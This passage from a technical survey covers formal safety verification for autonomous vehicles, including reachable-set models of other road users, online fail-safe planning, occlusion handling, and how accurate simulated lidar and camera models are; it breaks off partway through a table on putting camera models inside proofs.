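Koschi calls the remaining behaviour "acceptable". On a two-way road, the limit on lanes matters most because it keeps the oncoming car's reachable set on its own side. According to the model, the ego vehicle can then pass safely. If the oncoming car crosses over and causes a crash, the safety verdict was still correct for the model, and the other driver is to blame.

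The limits are adjustable, so when the ego vehicle sees a road user break a rule, the software loosens or drops that rule for that road user. This works well with a speeding driver, who will probably go on speeding. It helps little against the oncoming car that swerves. If the centre line runs through the middle of the 1.7-metre gap, the swerving car reaches the line after 0.46 seconds and hits the ego vehicle after 0.65 seconds, which leaves the ego vehicle 0.19 seconds to respond.

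Computing every place a car could reach and then erasing the illegal ones does not remove all illegal behaviour from the reachable set. A driver who overtakes where it is forbidden and then pulls back in ends up in a legal place, but could not have reached it so soon by obeying the rules. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) compares this method with one that checks the whole movement against the rules. In an example with a no-passing sign, the second method yields the set of all legal behaviours.

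Pedestrians are harder to restrict, because they can change direction quickly and have no lanes. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes a zebra crossing with one pedestrian and two approaching automated cars. With conventional methods, the pedestrian's reachable set is so large that neither car can proceed. The paper proposes building smaller sets from recorded pedestrian movements, sorted by what the pedestrian is currently doing. Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues had taken a similar approach to drivers in *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017), looking for the smallest set that fits a collection of observed trajectories. Such sets are much more useful for planning, but they can miss behaviour that was absent from the recordings. These omissions may go unnoticed, unlike the explicit exclusions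 in a traffic rule.

### Checking the plan while the car drives

Traffic rules alone do not make the sets small enough for a long manoeuvre. In the several seconds it takes to overtake, some legal behaviour of some other driver will usually get in the way. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, solve this by verifying only the beginning of the manoeuvre, together with a way out. The car repeats the following steps as it drives:

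1. An ordinary planner chooses a comfortable path, on the assumption that other road users will do what is most likely.
2. The software computes reachable sets for all legal movements of the road users it has detected.
3. It finds the last moment on the planned path from which the car can still escape a collision.
4. From there it plans a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill or swerving onto the shoulder. The fallback has to avoid every reachable set and end in a state in which the car can stay safe indefinitely.
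5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the planned path up to that moment. If it fails, the car carries out the fallback from the previous round.

The car therefore always has a verified fallback. It can start along a path that is too risky as a whole, and as it moves forward it can observe what other road users are doing, which often allows the next part to be verified as safe too. The method also makes E far smaller than it would be at design time, because the software on board has to account only for the vehicles and people around the car over the next few seconds, while engineers verifying a car before its release have to consider every arrangement of traffic it might meet.

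Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. To show that the safety layer does not depend on a sensible planner, they used a deliberately bad one, which picked random speeds and made the car swing from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car in its lane, and the fallback stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In another test, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, it steered round a foam pedestrian. The BMW avoided a collision in every experiment. In the three described in detail, the verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds.

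To measure how often such a system would interfere in ordinary traffic, the researchers recorded four drives in March 2019 on a 17-kilometre route between Munich and nearby Unterschleißheim. A human drove, and the software checked the driver's actions afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, it made 6,157 checks covering roughly 23 minutes. It found a valid fallback in 6,056 of them and would have intervened in the other 101, or 1.64 percent.

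Pek and Althoff examined all 101 interventions by hand and judged 47 of them justified. In 26 the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead, in 3 a pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road, and in 18 the car's information about its surroundings was too uncertain. The other 54 were false alarms. Of these, 33 occurred because the model did not yet include right-of-way rules, 14 came from errors in the numerical software, and 7 were caused by a single vehicle that had driven into a car park and off the map, where the model placed no limits on its movement. Counting the 18 uncertain cases as justified is debatable, because they show only that the software could not rule out danger. Excluding them leaves 29 interventions that responded to a clear hazard.

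The false alarms were short. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and reduced the car's speed by 30 percent, which Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed immediately. This is good evidence that over-approximate models can be useful, but it comes from one route, and the study was not closed-loop because the recorded traffic could not react to braking that never took place. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) also reports a user study with an adaptive cruise control system, in which the safety layer made people feel safer and more comfortable.

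Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may break. Their own guarantee has a similar limitation. In the driving experiments, the model capped the acceleration of other vehicles at 5 m/s² and the speed of pedestrians at 2 m/s. Running children and cars in an emergency stop exceed these limits. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

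The method accepts a path from any planner, so it can also supervise software that nobody knows how to verify. *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to a large language model that makes driving decisions. *SanDRA* uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to help identify which options would break traffic rules, and reachable sets to mark the areas the car must not enter. The guarantee again covers only behaviour consistent with the assumed rules and models.

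### Road users out of sight

A model that contains only the road users the car has detected will miss a cyclist behind a lorry. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three collisions that Waymo reported to NHTSA. In October 2023, a Waymo car in San Francisco collided with a car that had been behind a city bus. In February 2024, another Waymo car struck a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck. In the third collision, in Phoenix in April 2024, an SUV blocked the view of a vehicle turning left across the Waymo car's path.

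Koschi represents traffic that may be hidden from the sensors with imaginary road users called phantoms. The software traces the edge of the area the sensors can see and finds every place where a lane or a pavement crosses it. At each place that could matter to the ego vehicle, it adds a phantom that may have any permitted speed and computes its reachable set as for any other road user. One phantom can represent all the vehicles that might be queued behind it, since the nearest is the most dangerous. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) used a similar method in a trial planner, which prevented all collisions in its tests and still moved through traffic fast enough.

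Phantoms are another form of over-approximation, because most hidden places are empty. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) criticises earlier phantom methods for often making the car too cautious, and proposes a speed limit that depends on the estimated risk. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) identifies a more specific flaw in phantom methods, which is that they plan as though the phantom might still be there several seconds later, although by then the car will have moved closer, gained a view round the corner and been able to react. The paper also considers it a weak guarantee that the car will be stationary in any collision, because other road users may be unable to avoid a car stopped in their way.

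Nyberg and colleagues build the later observation into the plan by constructing a tree of possible futures. On the optimistic branch, visible road users behave as expected and no hidden ones appear. Other branches cover everything that hidden but law-abiding road users could do, and the car must have a safe response on each. The planner also uses earlier sensor data. If a side street was empty one second ago, a car that obeys a limit of 14 m/s can have come at most 14 metres into it. In a simulated scenario with a blocked view, the planner drove less cautiously while keeping its guarantee against collisions, which assumes that the car correctly perceives everything in its line of sight.

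The assumed speed of a hidden pedestrian still has a large effect. Suppose a parked van blocks the view of the pavement, and the edge of the van is 2 metres from the ego vehicle's path. A pedestrian who steps out at speed p reaches that path in 2/p seconds. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 0.5v + v²/12 metres to stop from speed v. If it is closer than that when the pedestrian appears, its front must pass the pedestrian's line within 2/p seconds. The vehicle can always either stop in time or pass first only if v is at most 12(2/p − 0.5).

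For a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s, this allows the car to pass at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. If hidden pedestrians may move at 2 m/s, the car has to slow to 6 m/s. At 4 m/s, which a running child can reach, no speed is low enough for the car to pass a parked van. Engineers who want the car to drive down a street lined with parked vehicles have to exclude running children from the model or accept that the guarantee does not hold there.

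### Refining a model of traffic

Engineers can begin with a very coarse model and add detail only where the model produces a collision, instead of choosing the limits once. This method is called abstraction refinement, and SLAM used it on device drivers. Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* applies it to traffic with three models of another vehicle. In the coarsest, the vehicle has a maximum speed but can change direction instantly, so the area it can reach is a disc. In the second, its acceleration is limited, and in the third, it follows its lane.

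The oncoming car in the earlier example has a top speed of 14 m/s and is one second from passing the ego vehicle. In the coarsest model, it could be anywhere within 14 metres of its present position after that second. If its acceleration is limited to 8 m/s², it could be up to 4 metres from its expected position, an area that still includes the ego vehicle's lane. Only the lane-following model rules out a collision. Each model contains every real behaviour, so the area common to all three does too, and the software can discard the rest. If the car were 80 metres away, the coarsest model alone would rule out a collision.

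This saves a lot of computing time. In a simulated junction with three other vehicles, the coarsest model was enough for two of them, and only the third needed all three models. The check took 12 milliseconds, about an eighth of the time needed to compute everything. If time runs out before the software has ruled out a collision, the car uses its fallback.

SLAM could check a counterexample against the original code, but traffic has no equivalent. Gruber and Althoff note that the ego vehicle usually has no exact model of another road user, unless that vehicle transmits one. Their refinement ends with the lane-following model, which is itself an approximation. If a collision is still possible under that model, the software cannot determine whether a real driver would ever cause it.

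A false alarm is tolerable for a car on the road, since it causes only a moment of braking. An engineer verifying a design before release has to decide whether to change the car or exclude the behaviour from E. One recording of a driver crossing the centre line is enough to prove that the behaviour is real, but even a thousand hours without one do not prove that it never happens.

The 33 false alarms on the route near Munich arose because the model predicted that other vehicles would turn in front of the BMW. Pek and Althoff classed the alarms as false because right-of-way rules forbid those turns. Koschi's later version of the prediction includes priority at junctions, which should remove alarms of this kind. But a model in which everyone gives way as required would exclude the left-turn crash in Tempe that the VerifAI team recreated.

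## Lidar models and the effects that change the car's decisions

Pek and Althoff's guarantee for their BMW assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. A real lidar sometimes returns nothing from an obstacle in plain view, and sometimes returns points from empty space. Engineers who include the lidar in E must therefore model these faults as well as the street. The usual method is ray casting, which reproduces the geometry but omits most of the faults. Adding them all would take a lot of work, so engineers want to know which ones change what the car does.

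### From a laser pulse to a point cloud

Most lidars on self-driving cars are spinning time-of-flight sensors. Such a sensor sends out a short pulse of infrared light and times how long the reflection takes to come back. If the round trip takes a time Δt, the distance to the object is

d = cΔt/2

where c is the speed of light. The division by two is there because the pulse covers the distance twice. For a van 40 metres ahead, Δt is 267 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres. The distance and the direction of the pulse together give a point in space. The lasers sit in a spinning column, each at a different vertical angle. The Velodyne HDL-64E, which Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020) simulated in *LiDARsim*, has 64 lasers, turns about ten times a second and records around 110,000 points per turn. These points form a point cloud.

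A pulse produces a point only if enough light comes back. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, in *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023), describe the returning power P_r with the lidar range equation:

P_r = P_t D² η_atm η_sys σ / (4π R⁴ β²)

Here P_t is the power of the outgoing pulse, D the diameter of the receiver, R the distance to the target and β the angle at which the beam widens. The two η terms are the fractions of light that remain after losses in the air and in the sensor. The target's cross section, σ, is large for big, bright surfaces that face the sensor. The sensor records a point only if P_r stands out enough from sunlight and other background light.

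When the distance to a very small object doubles, the returning light falls to a sixteenth. For a surface wider than the beam, such as the back of a van, it falls only to a quarter, because the spreading beam lights up a larger patch and σ grows with R². Colour also affects how far away a sensor can detect an object. Suppose a sensor can just detect a white van, which reflects 80 percent of the light, at 200 metres. A black van that reflects 10 percent returns an eighth as much, so the sensor cannot detect it beyond about 71 metres, even in perfectly clear air.

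Ray casting replaces all of this with geometry. The simulator contains three-dimensional models of the road, the buildings and the vehicles. For each pulse, it draws a straight line from the laser in the direction of the beam, finds the first surface the line meets and puts a point there. If the lidar is 2 metres above an empty road and the beam points 2 degrees downwards, the line meets the asphalt after 57 metres. If a van is parked 40 metres ahead, the line meets its rear about 60 centimetres above the ground, and the simulator records a distance of 40.02 metres. In the simplest version, every line that meets a surface produces exactly one point, so the black van is as easy to detect at 200 metres as the white one.

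### What simple ray casting leaves out

| Effect | Cause | Result in a real point cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pulses | Too little light returns from a distant, dark or steeply angled surface | Objects have gaps or disappear |
| Multiple echoes | One pulse meets several surfaces, such as leaves and the wall behind them, or bounces between shiny ones | Extra points, some of them where nothing exists |
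| Spurious points | Light returns from an unexpected direction, spills over from a very bright surface or bounces off exhaust fumes | Points in empty space |
| Noisy points | The returning light has no clear peak, for example from a thin pole | Wrong distances |
| Uneven beam spacing | Manufacturers concentrate the lasers near the horizon | More points on distant objects, fewer on near ones |
| Rolling shutter | The ego vehicle moves while the sensor turns | A distorted scene |
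| Motion blur | Other road users move while the sensor turns | Vehicles shift, stretch or shrink |
| Weather | Fog, rain and snow absorb and scatter light | More lost pulses and more spurious points |

A simulator can easily include rolling shutter and motion blur by giving each pulse its own firing time and moving the cars accordingly. Lost pulses are harder to simulate because they depend on materials and angles that a virtual street may not specify. In *LiDARsim*, Manivasagam and colleagues found that a real lidar returns about 10 percent fewer points than ray casting predicts.

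The missing points are spread unevenly. Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (*Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, 2023) recorded driverless race cars on an oval track in Las Vegas and replayed the same laps in a simulator. A target car returned 219 points on average in reality and 251 in the simulation, and at least once the real lidar got none from it. The real scans had few points on the wheels, partly because tyres are dark.

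Deleting points at random therefore achieves little. *LiDARsim* trained a neural network to predict which pulses would be lost from the distance, angle and recorded brightness of each surface. It then trained vehicle detectors on the simulated data and tested them on real data, scoring them by average precision, a standard measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. The score was 69.2 out of 100 when the simulator kept every point, 69.4 when it deleted 10 percent at random and 71.6 when the network chose which points to delete. A detector trained on real data scored 75.2.

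### The same highway, real and simulated

Several steps separate detection from braking, so a detector's score doesn't directly measure the effect on driving. To find out which lidar effects change the driving decision, Manivasagam and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto recorded twenty 20-second clips on the US-101 highway in California, using a car with three spinning lidars. They rebuilt every clip in a simulator with the same road, the same vehicles in the same positions and the same sensors, taking the shapes of the road and vehicles from lidar recordings. They then fed the real and simulated point clouds for each moment to the same driving system, which detects vehicles, predicts their movements and plans the car's path for the next five seconds.

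They measured the domain gap, the difference in the system's behaviour between the two inputs, at several stages. Detection agreement scores the vehicles detected in the simulated data against those detected in the real data, treating the latter as correct. A score of 1 means the detections are identical. Two detections match only if the area their outlines share is at least 70 percent of the area they cover together. Plan discrepancy measures how far apart the two planned paths are, and 0 means they are the same. The paper defines it both as a distance in metres and as a sum of squared distances, so the values are mainly useful for comparison.

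Ordinary accuracy scores can hide such differences. A system that finds 90 of 100 vehicles in both the real and the simulated data has the same accuracy on each, but it may miss a different ten. When Manivasagam and colleagues added echoes and spurious points to the simulation, the difference in average precision between real and simulated data grew slightly, from 0.047 to 0.056, even though detection agreement improved from 0.77 to 0.83 and plan discrepancy fell from 3.22 to 2.50.

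The team could switch motion blur, rolling shutter and the true beam spacing on and off in the simulator. They had no comparable model of lost pulses, echoes or noise, so they copied these effects from the real recording. They matched real and simulated points by direction, which let them delete simulated points with no real match, add real points missing from the simulation, or replace a simulated distance with the real one. The table's baseline includes motion blur, rolling shutter and the true beam spacing, and each of the other rows changes it as described.

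| Simulated lidar | Detection agreement | Plan discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.77 | 3.22 |
| Without motion blur | 0.49 | 4.62 |
| With evenly spaced beams | 0.73 | 3.35 |
| With lost pulses deleted | 0.75 | 3.30 |
| With echoes added | 0.79 | 2.71 |
| With spurious points added | 0.81 | 3.21 |
| With wrong distances corrected | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| With lost pulses deleted and wrong distances corrected | 0.93 | 0.92 |

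Motion blur has the largest effect of the features that a simulator can easily include. At 30 m/s, a vehicle moves 3 metres during one turn of the sensor. A simulator without motion blur puts the vehicle where it is at the end of the turn, although the real laser may have hit it up to a tenth of a second earlier. Part of the drop to 0.49 comes from the strict matching rule, which counts two outlines of a 5-metre car as different vehicles if they are 0.9 metres apart. But the plans also diverged, so the shift affected the driving too. In city traffic at 10 m/s, the vehicle would move a third as far, so the effect should be smaller.

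Rolling shutter made almost no difference. Manivasagam and colleagues suspect this is because their driving system already corrects the lidar data for the car's own movement. The system cannot correct for motion blur in the same way, because it would need the speed of every other vehicle.

Echoes from the long-range lidar made up only about 5 percent of the points, yet adding them to the simulation reduced the plan discrepancy by 16 percent. In one scene with a truck, the detector failed on the simulated data because the echoes were missing, and the system planned an unsafe path. But once the team had added the spurious points and corrected the distances, adding echoes didn't change any of the scores.

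Deleting the lost pulses and correcting the wrong distances together gave the best result, removing over 70 percent of the plan discrepancy. Deleting the lost pulses alone made the plans slightly worse. *Supplementary Material for Towards Zero Domain Gap* reports that, with both corrections, detection agreement was 1.00 within 40 metres of the car but only 0.62 beyond 150 metres.

Replacing a simulated distance with the real one corrects noise as well as errors caused by badly shaped vehicles or by windows that the simulator treats as solid. A real pulse can pass through a car's window and reflect off something behind it, which makes the simulated distance wrong by many metres. Both small and large errors matter. Correcting only errors below 2 metres lowered the plan discrepancy to 2.47, and correcting only those above 10 metres lowered it to 2.75. Vehicle shape mattered too. When the team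 replaced the shapes taken from lidar recordings with purchased 3D models, agreement fell to 0.68. In one scene, the purchased model was larger than the real car and hid another car behind it.

These corrections require a real recording of the same scene, so they can diagnose the simulator's errors but cannot be applied to scenes without a recording, such as a crash that engineers want to try out in simulation. For a new scene, the simulator would have to predict the lost pulses and the true distances from its own model of shapes and materials.

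### How far the highway results apply

The study was open-loop, so the car never carried out the plans. This kept the real and simulated traffic identical, but it also prevented a small difference between two plans from growing. In a closed loop, a car that brakes slightly later is closer to the van in the next point cloud, and the difference may then increase or disappear. The earlier *LiDARsim* study included closed-loop tests in 110 simulated scenes where a car hidden by a bus turns into the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle's planner avoided a crash in 90 percent of them. These scenes had no real version for comparison, so the result does not show whether the simulated lidar changed the outcome.

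All twenty clips came from one highway in good conditions, without fog, heavy rain or snow. The driving system also ignored the brightness of the returning light, which other systems use. Manivasagam and colleagues repeated the tests with two variants of the system to find out whether the results depended on it. One had the same design but different training, and gave similar results. The other predicts which areas of road will be occupied, instead of detecting individual vehicles. Correcting for both lost pulses and wrong distances reduced its plan discrepancy from 15.58 to 4.28, so these effects mattered here too. But adding echoes left the discrepancy at 15.58, although this variant relied entirely on the long-range lidar. How much echoes matter may therefore depend on the software that processes them.

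Later work supports the finding on beam spacing. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations* (Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues, 2026) compares a real 128-laser sensor with a simulated version in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. The real sensor covers 40 degrees vertically, but 104 of its lasers point into a band of about 10 degrees near the horizon. CARLA spaces the lasers evenly by default. A car 1.5 metres tall and 50 metres away spans 1.7 degrees, so about 17 of the real sensor's lasers can hit it, but only 5 or 6 of the simulated ones can.

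Degenstein and colleagues counted the points on a car and on a pedestrian as each moved away from the sensor. For every metre of distance, they calculated the relative error in the simulated count, then subtracted the average error from 1 to get a similarity score. The simulation scored 0.267 for the car and 0.213 for the pedestrian with even spacing, and 0.709 and 0.559 with the true spacing. Differences between the real person and the simulated one probably explain part of the remaining error for the pedestrian. The test used only one run for each case, and a count of points does not show whether a detector would find the pedestrian. But the test requires few resources, and it shows that copying the figures from a sensor's data sheet is not enough.

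A simulated lidar can also make the car look better than it is. Huch and colleagues trained a detector on their real race-car data. It scored 62.5 percent on simulated laps and 52.0 percent on real ones, because the simulated cars had more points and less noise. Errors in the real cars' position labels, which came partly from GPS, may explain some of the difference. The *LiDARsim* detector trained on real data also scored higher in simulation than on real data, 77.9 against 75.2. Engineers may therefore approve a detector because it did well on data that are too clean.

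The race-car study also tested a detector trained on simulated laps on real ones. It scored 38.2 percent, almost 14 percentage points below a detector trained on real data. Adding random noise of about 2 centimetres to the simulated distances raised the score to 41.6 percent, while deleting 20 percent of the points at random lowered it slightly. This agrees with the finding in *LiDARsim* that which points are lost matters more than how many.

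When such scores differ, the sensor model is only one possible cause. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025) criticises comparisons that combine sensor noise, errors in the virtual street and the behaviour of the neural network into a single score. It proposes using accurate 3D models of real streets and measuring the geometry of the point clouds separately from the network's performance. *A Unified Generative Framework for Realistic Lidar Simulation in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) instead learns the sensor's behaviour from recordings, using a network that generates whole point clouds.

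### A lidar inside a proof

A simulator can use a very detailed model of the street because it calculates one point cloud at a time. A proof has to cover every position and heading at once, so it requires a formula that gives each lidar reading as a function of the car's state. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) derives such a formula for a very simple environment, a hallway with bare walls and right-angled turns.

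The ego vehicle was a one-tenth-scale racing car. Its lidar measured 1,081 rays, spaced a quarter of a degree apart, up to 5 metres away. A neural network received some of these readings ten times a second and steered the car at constant throttle. The requirement Φ was that the car never come within 30 centimetres of a wall during a 7-second drive through one turn. The car had no separate perception software, so the interface was the lidar data.

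The formula for one wall takes a single line. If the wall is at a distance d, measured straight across, and the ray points at an angle φ away from that shortest line, the reading is

r = d / cos φ

In the turn, a ray can hit any of four walls. Let γ be the direction of the ray relative to the hallway, which is the car's heading plus the fixed angle of the ray on the sensor. Straight ahead is 0° and right is negative. Let γ_R and γ_L be the directions of the two corners. For a right turn the model is

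r = d_right / cos(90° + γ), if γ ≤ γ_R

r = d_near / cos(180° + γ), if γ_R < γ ≤ −90°

r = d_front / cos γ, if −90° < γ ≤ γ_L

r = d_left / cos(90° − γ), if γ > γ_L

The four distances follow from the car's position. "Near" refers to the wall of the next hallway that starts at the inside corner, and "front" to the wall opposite it. The formulas express ray casting algebraically and, like the simplest simulators, assume that every ray returns from the first surface it meets.

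The division by the cosine makes verification difficult because it can turn a small uncertainty in the car's heading into a large uncertainty in the lidar reading. Suppose a wall is 1 metre away and a ray points 75 degrees away from the shortest line to it, which gives a reading of 3.86 metres. If the heading is uncertain by 1 degree either way, the angle lies between 74 and 76 degrees and the reading between 3.63 and 4.13 metres, a spread of half a metre. For a ray that points straight at the wall, the same uncertainty changes the reading by less than a millimetre. The verifier has to pass the whole spread to the neural network, which produces a range of steering angles, and these make the next heading more uncertain.

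Corners cause a different problem, because a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls if the car's heading is uncertain. The verifier then has to follow both possibilities as separate paths, each with its own formula, for the rest of the drive. If ten rays could each hit either of two walls, and the verifier treated them independently, it would face 1,024 combinations. Ivanov and colleagues limited the number of paths by dividing the 20-centimetre range of starting positions into pieces of half a centimetre or less and verifying each separately. In the cases that finished, a piece needed between one and three paths on average.

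Verisig, a tool that over-approximates the car's reachable sets, verified seven of the twelve networks that used 21 lidar rays. With 41 rays, it verified one of two networks except for 2 of the 100 pieces, which had not finished after 24 hours. With 61 rays, it verified neither network within the time allowed. The practical limit was therefore around 40 rays, less than 4 percent of a full scan.

The neural network took up only about 10 percent of the computing time. The rest went to the car's motion and, above all, the lidar model. The environment was therefore harder to verify than the network in this case, and a faster method for analysing neural networks would have helped very little.

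A few rays are enough for a bare hallway. The team used a 230-degree field of view, so 21 evenly spaced rays are 11.5 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of 1 metre between them at a distance of 5 metres. A pedestrian could stand in this gap without touching a ray. On a street, a proof with so few rays would leave out obstacles that the full sensor could detect.

### Reflections in the real hallway

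Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car through a hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. The real hallway contained reflective surfaces, which can deflect a pulse so that it never returns to the sensor. The lidar then gives the same reading as if there were no wall in that direction, a case the formula excludes. The team tested each of the twelve 21-ray networks in ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them exposed.

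One network that Verisig had verified drove safely in 9 of 10 runs with the surfaces covered and in 0 of 10 with them exposed. Another verified network dropped from 9 safe runs to 2. The proofs did not apply to the real hallway because E omitted the deflected pulses, just as it omitted the misses at dusk in the parked-van example.

The other five verified networks were safe in 9 of 10 runs even with the surfaces exposed. The team had trained them with a different learning method, which seems to have made them less sensitive to missing rays. Verification had not tested this sensitivity, so it could not distinguish them from the two that crashed.

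With the hallway's surfaces covered, the seven verified networks drove safely in 64 of 70 runs (91 percent), and the five unverified networks in 45 of 50 (90 percent). Verisig had not found those five unsafe, but had crashed or run out of time while checking them. These results do not clearly support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving. They do support the conclusion that the lidar model was fairly accurate when few rays were deflected, although some rays still failed and at least one such failure caused the car to crash.

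The team later reproduced the faults in simulation by removing five rays at random near the turn. The network that had failed all ten exposed runs then drove safely in only 24 percent of simulated runs, while two of the more robust networks did so in 75 and 83 percent. The team could therefore improve E once they had watched the real car crash and examined its scans. But they could not train a network that coped reliably with the missing rays, so they had no robust controller to verify against the improved model.

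### Verifying lidar since 2019

Later tools have made the racing-car proof faster without adding many rays. In 2021 Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues presented *Verisig 2.0*, which describes sets of states with polynomials and an error margin, and slows the growth of that margin. For a car with 21 rays and a starting range half a centimetre wide, it took 3,411 seconds, while the original Verisig took 52,021 on the same machine. Spreading the analysis of the neural network over 40 processor cores instead of one reduced the time by only 7 percent, because most of the work was again outside the network.

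Other researchers simplified the problem. Before the racing-car study, *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) divided the space around a robot into regions in which each lidar reading follows a linear formula. According to Ivanov and colleagues, the lidar in that work kept a fixed orientation, which avoids the difficulty with the heading. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides a track into segments and analyses them separately. It assumes that the controller always knows which segment the car is in, so the model doesn't cover mistakes about the segment.

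*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds random noise to each distance measured by the racing car's 21 lidar rays. This covers small measurement errors, but a deflected pulse is a different kind of fault because it makes a whole section of wall disappear, and several neighbouring rays may fail together.

The most recent approach leaves the rays out of the proof. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, argue that ray formulas cannot capture effects such as reflected pulses. In their version of the racing car, a neural network estimates the car's state from lidar data, and a conventional controller steers according to the estimate. They compare the estimates with the true values in a set of example drives and calculate limits on the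 error that should hold throughout at least 95 percent of new drives. The verifier then works from the estimated state instead of the lidar data, and needs only the error limits, the controller and the equations of motion.

The error limits vary with the car's position and heading, since reflections occur mainly where the sensor faces certain surfaces at certain angles. This avoids applying the worst error everywhere, but it brings back branching, because the verifier has to follow both cases when the car might be in either of two regions with different limits. Geng and colleagues therefore merge similar branches by averaging their sets and widening the average's error margin until it contains all of them. This shortens the calculation but over-approximates the car's behaviour.

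With this method, the number of rays no longer restricts the proof, and the error limits can account for reflections without modelling them. But the example drives must come from the conditions in which the car will operate. If the team had collected them in the covered hallway, the calculated limits would have been too small for the exposed hallway, and the car could still have crashed after passing verification.

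## Camera models, from projection to generated video

A camera records light from the sun, street lamps and headlights, and software has to infer distances from the flat image, whereas a lidar supplies its own light and measures distance directly. If engineers put the camera in E, they have to model the geometry of the street, the light in it, and everything the lens, sensor and camera software do to that light before the neural network receives an image.

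### From light to pixels

The simplest model is the pinhole camera, in which every ray of light passes through a single point. Suppose an object is X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead. It appears in the image at

u = u₀ + fX/Z

v = v₀ + fY/Z

Here (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image, and v counts pixels downwards. f is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one pixel, so it is also in pixels. A camera with a 6-millimetre lens and pixels 0.006 millimetres wide has f = 1,000. In its image, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 34 pixels high at 50 metres and 68 pixels high at 25 metres.

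A small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels, so the image alone does not determine Z. One way to recover it is to assume that the road is flat. If the camera is h = 1.5 metres above the road and points exactly at the horizon, the feet of a pedestrian 50 metres away appear 1,000 × 1.5/50 = 30 pixels below the centre. The software can reverse the calculation:

Z = fh/(v − v₀)

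This estimate is very sensitive to the camera's pitch, its tilt up or down. An unnoticed error of 0.1 degrees shifts the image by only 1.7 pixels, with these results:

| True distance | Pixels below the horizon | Estimate if the camera tilts up 0.1° | Estimate if it tilts down 0.1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 75 | 19.5 m | 20.5 m |
| 50 m | 30 | 47 m | 53 m |
| 100 m | 15 | 90 m | 113 m |

The error grows roughly with the square of the distance. It also depends on the car's motion, because braking makes the nose dip. If the nose dips by half a degree and the software does not correct for this, the pedestrian at 50 metres seems to be 71 metres away. An environment model that treats the car as a rigid box misses this effect. The software could instead use the pedestrian's height in the image, which pitch hardly changes, but then it has to guess the real height. If it assumes 1.7 metres and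 the pedestrian is a child of 1.2 metres, the estimate is again about 71 metres.

A real lens also bends straight lines. In a common approximation, a point at a distance r from the image centre, measured in focal lengths, moves to r(1 + kr²). With k = −0.1 and a focal length of 1000 pixels, a point 500 pixels from the centre moves 12.5 pixels inwards. Calibration removes most of this distortion, but it cannot correct for raindrops on the glass or flare from a low sun.

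The exposure time determines how much light each pixel collects and how much moving objects blur. During a 10-millisecond exposure, a car crossing 20 metres ahead at 15 m/s moves 7.5 pixels across the image, while a pedestrian crossing at the same distance at 1.5 m/s moves less than one. At night, the image is noisier unless the exposure is longer. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next, which is 1 percent for a bright pixel with 10,000 electrons and 10 percent for a dark one with 100.

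Many cameras read their rows one after another, which is known as rolling shutter. If a camera takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,000 rows while the ego vehicle is turning at 30 degrees per second, the last row is about 10 pixels out of line with the first. The misalignment within the image of a single vehicle is much smaller. The crossing car covers about 75 rows, which the camera reads in 1.5 milliseconds, so its roof and wheels are only about one pixel out of line.

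The camera's software then processes the image. Each pixel of a typical colour sensor measures only red, green or blue, and the software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. It also adjusts the colours, brightens dark areas and smooths out noise. Some simulators add equally strong random noise to every pixel of a finished image. This is wrong because real noise is stronger relative to the signal in dark areas, and the processing spreads it over neighbouring pixels.

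Whether a network will miss a pedestrian depends on the network as well as on these sizes in pixels. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured which parts of an image matter to a controller by covering one small patch at a time and recording how much the controller's command changed. They then trained their camera model to be most accurate where covering a patch changed the command most, since the controller ignores most of the background. Accuracy in this sense depends on both the camera and the controller, so engineers who replace the network have to check the camera model again.

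### Three ways to put a camera inside a proof

For a proof, the camera model must cover every image the camera could produce from a range of positions. Researchers have described such sets in three ways.

| Model of the camera | What it allows that reality does not | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact geometry of a simple scene | Behaviour added by treating nearby states as one region | Everything except a few known shapes |
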